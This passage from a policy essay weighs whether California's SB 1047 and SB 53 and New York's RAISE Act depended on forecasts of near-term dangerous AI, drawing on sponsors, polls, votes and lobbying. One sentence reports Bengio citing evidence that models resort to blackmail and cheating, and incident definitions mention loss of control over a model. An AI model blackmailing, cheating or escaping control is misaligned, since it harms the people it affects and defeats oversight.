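| 3 years | 21% | 37% | 90% |
| 10 years | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| 20 years | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| 50 years | 1% | 3% | 13% |

California took roughly two years to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to a law in force. Moving the median forecast from three years to twenty cuts the chance of being caught without a law during that time from 37 percent to 7 percent. But a law is easy to postpone more than once, and a legislature that accepts a 7 percent chance for five consecutive two-year periods has accepted a 29 percent chance over the ten years.

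An example with invented costs shows why the strict duties depend on the forecast more than the light ones do. Suppose the capability would cause $1 billion in damage as soon as it arrived. A disclosure law with a one-in-ten chance of preventing the damage is worth $37 million over the two years if T is 3, and $6.7 million if T is 20. If it costs developers $2 million over that time, it is worth passing on either forecast. A stricter law with a one-in-two chance of preventing the damage is worth $185 million if T is 3, and about $33 million if T is 20. If that law costs $50 million, it is worth passing only on the shorter forecast.

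Assuming a constant yearly chance makes sense for someone who is very unsure when the danger will arrive, but not for a skeptic who thinks that nothing much can happen for ten years and that the danger will then grow. For that skeptic, the chance over the next two years is close to zero, so the table greatly overstates the risk of waiting.

The calculation also leaves out a law's effects before dangerous capability arrives. Published frameworks and honest test results are useful in those years, so the figures understate the case for disclosure. However, the percentages exclude compliance costs, and my invented dollar figures include only two years of them.

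If T is 20, there is an even chance that developers will pay to comply for at least 20 years before the law prevents anything. The calculation also assumes that a law passed today would work as well as one passed two years later, which opponents of early rules dispute.

### Fixing the wrong definition

Legislators who define a danger before anyone has seen it will probably define it badly, and companies, agencies and other states may then build on that definition. Experience with SB 53 partly supports this argument, since New York copied its compute threshold and its definition of an incident, and both fell short in 2026. Ziosi and colleagues expect the choices California makes early in implementation to shape how it manages risk "for years to come".

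Supporters can reply that disclosure rules are easy to revise. Adding a section to a report disrupts a company much less than a change to a compulsory test around which it has organized its releases. California's legislature, for example, extended its breach-notification law to medical information and later to online passwords, and companies did not have to start again. Developers can also improve their own frameworks without a new law. New York's office can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act and can consider further reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident.

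A rule that costs companies little to adapt to can still be hard for a state to change. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. It must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. Those aims favor compute, which a developer can plan in advance, over measures of capability, which nobody knows until the model exists.

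The reply is therefore strongest for the contents of a report. It is weaker for who must report and what counts as an incident, because both states define these in their statutes, and those definitions failed in 2026.

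## Whether the duties would have passed under longer timelines

If most informed people in 2025 had expected dangerous AI capability to be decades away, some of the duties would still have been worth having, but the same legislators in Sacramento and Albany might not have passed them. The expectation of near-term capability probably mattered more for drafting the bills than for winning votes or a governor's signature. Without it, people would have had little reason to write duties organized around mass casualties. If someone had written them anyway, the lighter ones would probably still have passed.

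Whether the duties would have passed also depends on when expert opinion changed. If experts had given up their short timelines only in January 2025, the advocacy groups, the companies' safety promises and the text of SB 1047 would already have existed, and Wiener could still have argued for turning the promises into law. If experts had always expected slow progress, AI companies would have had little reason to promise to test their models for biological-weapons risks, and lawmakers would have had fewer promises to enforce.

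### Who would have drafted the bills

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, and Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted all three when he introduced the bill. Nathan Calvin, then at the Action Fund, wanted California to avoid AI's "most severe risks", and Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, wanted guardrails to protect "our generation and future generations". Neither gave a date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 quoted a passage on "existential risks from AIs" by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

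By then the Secure AI Project had replaced the Action Fund as a sponsor, and Calvin had moved to Encode. The sponsors were also making a different case in public. In a press release from Encode AI (2025), Calvin praised SB 53 for codifying "the voluntary commitments made by major tech companies", and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project said it would give the public "visibility" into how developers keep their systems secure. The warnings came from outside scientists. Geoffrey Hinton said AI's risks "could threaten us all", and Yoshua Bengio cited evidence that models can resort to blackmail and cheating.

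The design of the duties is better evidence of the sponsors' concerns than the change of tone, which doesn't mean that they were less worried. The duties define a reportable incident by the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over it, so the people who wrote them were thinking about catastrophe. Someone who mainly wanted honest advertising would hardly have chosen those definitions.

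Economic Security California Action (2024) had other reasons for backing SB 1047. When the Senate passed the bill that May, the group's director, Teri Olle, wanted AI to serve the public and "not just the interests and profits of a few powerful tech companies". She was most enthusiastic about CalCompute, the public computing cluster. In April 2025, she went to Sacramento to support SB 53 and a bill against price-fixing software on the same day (Economic Security California Action, 2025). That September, the group's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) put CalCompute ahead of the safety duties.

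None of those aims requires a forecast of dangerous capability, but alone they would probably have led to a different bill. Early versions of SB 53 combined whistleblower protections with CalCompute, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee said was meant "to counter the imbalance in access to AI infrastructure". A group concerned with market power would have wanted CalCompute and had no particular need for the protections. Such a group got less than it wanted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that, under the September text, the body that plans CalCompute starts work only if the legislature provides money.

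New York's sponsors might have acted just because companies had broken their promises. In a release on the New York State Senate website, they pointed out that many companies had volunteered to write safety plans, though no law required them to. But the RAISE Act borrowed heavily from California's bills at every stage, and without them New York would have had to come up with its own.

Some invented figures show why the drafting matters so much. Suppose that under longer timelines there was a 30 percent chance of anyone drafting such a bill, an 80 percent chance of a drafted bill passing, and an 80 percent chance of the governor signing it. A drafted bill would have a 64 percent chance of becoming law (0.8 × 0.8), but before anyone drafted it the chance would be only about 19 percent (0.3 × 0.64). Someone who assumes a drafted bill could therefore say the duties would have passed anyway, while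 someone who doesn't could accept the same figures and say the duties would never have existed.

### Skeptics who want transparency

Some people who already expect slow progress favor duties like those in SB 53. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will affect society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that it may be zero and that further research could settle the question.

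They nevertheless described better transparency as "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk. They also listed policies that should help whatever AI turns out to be, including:

- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI systems;
- compulsory reports of adverse events;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- legal protection for outside researchers;
- early warning systems.

The first three correspond to the main duties in SB 53, although Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed kinds of policy, not that bill. They also thought that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophe. A legislature that shared their view would probably have asked developers to report on those harms. It might have passed transparency and incident-reporting laws that did not mention biological weapons.

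Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that, in their experience, many of the scholars and advocates who opposed SB 1047 thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, "given how unconvincing the proffered justifications were" to anyone who rejected the bill's "unstated premises". This is fairly direct evidence that the stricter duties needed a premise many people did not accept. But the premise may not have been about timing, since someone who thinks AI will never escape human control would reject it on any timeline.

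The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) argues that a restriction needs a stronger justification when it rests on anticipated harm and burdens companies whose tools other people misuse. SB 1047's ban on risky releases fits that description. The paper says that people who see AI as a normal technology already agree with those who don't on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research.

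Auditing is the surprising item, because California's legislature removed audits from SB 53. If skeptics accept audits, doubt about timelines does not explain the removal well. The committee's explanation, that the cuts addressed opponents' concerns, is more convincing.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by Rishi Bommasani and other researchers, makes a similar distinction between disclosure and restriction. They wanted "highly committal policy" to meet a high standard of evidence, and considered scientific understanding of AI's risks "quite limited". But they recommended more transparency about how companies design and develop AI, partly because it would improve that understanding. Bommasani later helped write California's expert report, which lists Narayanan among the reviewers of its draft. So SB 53's emphasis on disclosure came partly from a process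 that included people who did not share the worries of the bill's sponsors.

Agreement of this kind isn't enough to pass a law. Kapoor and Narayanan observed that even on these points "we are yet to see concrete federal action". Many policies are sensible on every forecast, and legislators have time for only a few of them. A sponsor who believes that catastrophe may be close will spend two years pushing a bill, while a researcher who considers it a harmless improvement may only sign a letter. If everyone had expected slow progress, the disclosure duties might have had many supporters but nobody willing to push them through.

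### AB 2013, a disclosure law without a catastrophe

California passed another AI disclosure law in 2024, Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin's AB 2013, without relying on any claim about catastrophe. It requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the bill's stated aim was to let consumers compare AI systems and decide how much to trust them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with "garbage in, garbage out" and argued that Californians could not make informed choices without knowing what data had gone into a product.

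TechNet and nearly every other group that lobbies for major technology companies opposed Irwin's bill, KQED reported. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a company's choice of training data was itself a trade secret. Supporters included the California Labor Federation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The Assembly first passed the bill 56 to 8. Three months later, the final votes were 38 to 0 in the Senate and 75 to 0 in the Assembly, according to Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*. Newsom signed the bill in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

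AB 2013 is good evidence that California's legislature would make AI companies disclose information over the industry's objections, even without a forecast of disaster. It received more votes than SB 1047, which passed the Assembly 49 to 15. It also suggests that a requirement to publish a transparency report with basic facts about a model and its intended uses could have passed under much longer timelines.

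AB 2013 is weaker evidence about the other duties. Training data already mattered to artists, publishers and people worried about bias, so the bill had supporters with something at stake in 2024. Reports of a future loss of control have no such supporters until people fear that loss. AB 2013 also doesn't require companies to write and follow a safety plan or protect employees who report danger. Legislators had spent much of that year hearing about AI's dangers, so general unease may have helped even a bill that didn't mention them.

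The catastrophe premise may also make disclosure duties easier to defend in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued to overturn AB 2013, California's AI training-transparency law, arguing that it violates the company's free-speech rights. A federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), but xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the appeals court could undermine other disclosure laws too. A state's reason for compelling companies to publish something can affect whether the law survives. Preventing mass casualties may be an easier reason to defend than helping people compare chatbots, so a version of SB 53 without the catastrophe premise might have passed and then been more vulnerable in court.

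### What the polls asked

Supporters of SB 1047 cited David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which found that 77 percent of California voters favored the bill. Supporters of the RAISE Act cited a poll that found 84 percent support in New York. The pollster Matthew Shelter of Beacon Research announced that result as sponsored content three days before the legislature voted (Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*). Neither pollster reported asking voters when they expected AI to become dangerous.

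Binder's interviewers described a proposal covering companies that develop "the next generation of most powerful AI systems". The companies would have to test for catastrophic harm, such as a shutdown of the power grid or the creation of biological weapons, and add reasonable safeguards. "Next generation" suggests that the systems are coming soon, but the question included no date for the harm and none of the opponents' arguments. Shelter did not publish his exact question, but he described the bill in similar terms, as requiring tests for catastrophic risks before release.

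Other pollsters got very different results for SB 1047. Adam Rosenblatt of the firm Bold Decision found more opposition than support in August 2024 (Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). He warned respondents of fines on "small startup companies" that ignored "orders from state bureaucrats", and did not mention the dangers the bill was meant to prevent. The reference to small startups was also misleading, since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

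The fairest poll wording came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for tougher rules and wrote its September questions with Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full text of the main question, which includes arguments from both sides. The supporters' argument refers to "future powerful AI models", which could mean models due next year or in 2050.

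| Poll | Sample | What respondents heard about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 2024 | 800 likely California voters | Tests for catastrophic harm from the "next generation" | 77% | Not reported |
| Rosenblatt, August 2024 | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines on startups, and companies leaving the state | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September 2024 | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides, including danger from "future" models | 62% | 25% |
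| Shelter, May 2025 | 1,002 registered New York voters | Exact wording not published | 84% | 8% |

Support for SB 1047 in polls varied by 49 percentage points in four months, and differences in question wording explain that better than changes in opinion about AI. Most voters probably had no settled opinion of the bill. None of these polls tested whether timing mattered, which would have required telling half the respondents that experts expected the danger within a few years, telling the other half that it was decades away, and keeping everything else the same.

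Voters would probably have given some of the same answers under longer timelines. Binder found that 66 percent of voters distrusted AI companies to focus adequately on safety. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) made that distrust its main argument. Olle said the public didn't trust "Big Tech to regulate themselves". People can hold that view about a company even if its products will be harmless for twenty years. But in AIPI's poll, 54 percent of voters worried more about bad actors misusing AI than about the concentration of power in large companies, and only 31 percent worried more about the latter, so a campaign based on market power alone would have appealed to fewer of them.

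The polls may have mattered most as advice to politicians. Shelter, who had worked for years for the New York Assembly Democrats' campaign committee, reported that 64 percent of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who backed the RAISE Act. A legislator could act on that figure without having an opinion about AI timelines.

### How the votes divided

Bores gave the clearest later explanation of any legislator in October 2025, when he complained about broken promises. But he was explaining why he had sponsored a bill. The members whose votes he needed had less reason to explain themselves, and their recorded behavior is only weak evidence of their reasons.

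Economic Security California Action expected the early SB 53 to pass an April committee "on a consent vote", a procedure for bills that no one wants to debate. The bill divided the parties by the time it included safety plans and incident reports. According to the group, every Democrat on the Assembly Appropriations Committee supported it and the Republicans did not vote. The full Assembly then passed it 45 to 7 (California Legislature, 2025).

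Democrats have no obvious reason to expect dangerous AI sooner than Republicans do. Attitudes to regulating business explain a party split more easily, and those would have been much the same under longer timelines. However, one committee's vote is a small sample, and in New York most Republicans supported the stricter bill.

### What the governors would sign

Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 seems a natural way to test how much the forecast mattered, but it shows more about what a governor would sign than about what a legislature would pass. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 1047's release ban, audits and regulatory board as "politically rejected", and SB 53 as what California's political process would accept. That is only partly right, because both houses passed SB 1047 with those provisions in it before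 Newsom vetoed the bill.

Too many things also changed at once. The duties became lighter and the evidence of danger grew stronger, but an expert group had also endorsed disclosure, Anthropic had moved from lukewarm approval to support, and Newsom's own call for safety protocols would have made another veto awkward. Since the duties shrank while the evidence grew, their burden probably mattered more to him than the forecast did. But a governor confident that the danger was decades away might have vetoed even the lighter version as pointless paperwork.

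New York offers a cleaner comparison in one respect, because only six months separated the RAISE Act's passage from Hochul's signature. The public evidence about dangerous capability became more worrying in that time, yet she still insisted on removing the release ban. A short timeline was therefore not enough to keep the bill's strictest duty. The news report *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* describes the result as "much more favorable to tech companies".

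Both comparisons are flawed because they contrast lighter and heavier duties only at a time when many experts considered danger close. A better test would keep the duties the same and change the expectation. AB 2013 is closer to that test because it passed without a forecast, but its duties were different.

Hochul also heard from people with no interest in timelines. On December 12, 2025, New York parents, some of whom had lost children to what they called the harms of AI chatbots and social media, urged her to sign the original bill. In their letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), they presented the companies' lobbying as a threat to families. A coalition including the Tech Oversight Project argued in another letter that New York should not repeat its failure to regulate social media early. The RAISE Act would have done little about the harms those parents had suffered,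 so their support suggests that an AI safety bill could attract people for reasons that had little to do with its contents.

### Federal override, lobbying and the companies

Encode led five open letters against the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. By its own count, the letters represented more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. The U.S. Senate dropped the proposal in July 2025, and Wiener announced the expanded SB 53 within days. Olle cited the moratorium's defeat and federal inaction when urging California to "act now and get this done". The campaign had brought together groups that disagreed about AI but wanted states to keep their powers, and SB 53's sponsors could draw on them immediately.

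President Trump's executive order in December 2025 had a less certain effect. Shortly before he signed it, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway*, accused him of giving "Big Tech billionaires" what they wanted. Signing an AI law became a way for a Democratic governor to resist the president. But the order also made it safer to copy California, because similar state laws are a less convenient target than conflicting ones. The order may have helped the RAISE Act become law while also weakening it.

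Lobbying mostly worked against the bills. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network's Google advertisements against the RAISE Act had appeared more than six million times between late June and October 2025. Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since technology companies fought his social media bill two years earlier. That comparison suggests companies will spend heavily to fight rules on their products even when no one is predicting a catastrophe. Leading the Future, a political fund financed partly by Andreessen Horowitz, announced in November that it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress. The announcement came too late to affect the June vote, but other legislators considering a similar bill would have noticed it.

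Longer timelines would have deprived the sponsors of their best argument, but they would probably have reduced this opposition too. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies partly because they expect rapid progress. If they had expected decades of slow improvement, the companies would have had less money for lobbying and less fear of losing a race.

The companies' growing support is the strongest practical reason to think that the disclosure duties could have passed without the forecast. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 requires what leading developers already claimed to do. A developer that publishes its safety plans loses little from a law requiring its rivals to do the same, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener promoted the bill as creating "a level playing field". After supporting SB 53, Anthropic paid for a survey of Massachusetts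 voters on AI safety rules, MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic lobbyist Beauclarine Thomas described the choice as "state action versus no action", according to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026).

This commercial reason would still have applied if people had begun to expect slower progress only in 2025, because the companies had already written their plans. It would have been much weaker if everyone had always expected slow progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks in their plans because they thought their models might reach those thresholds. Without that expectation, they might have published general documentation about their products, and legislators might have made that compulsory instead.
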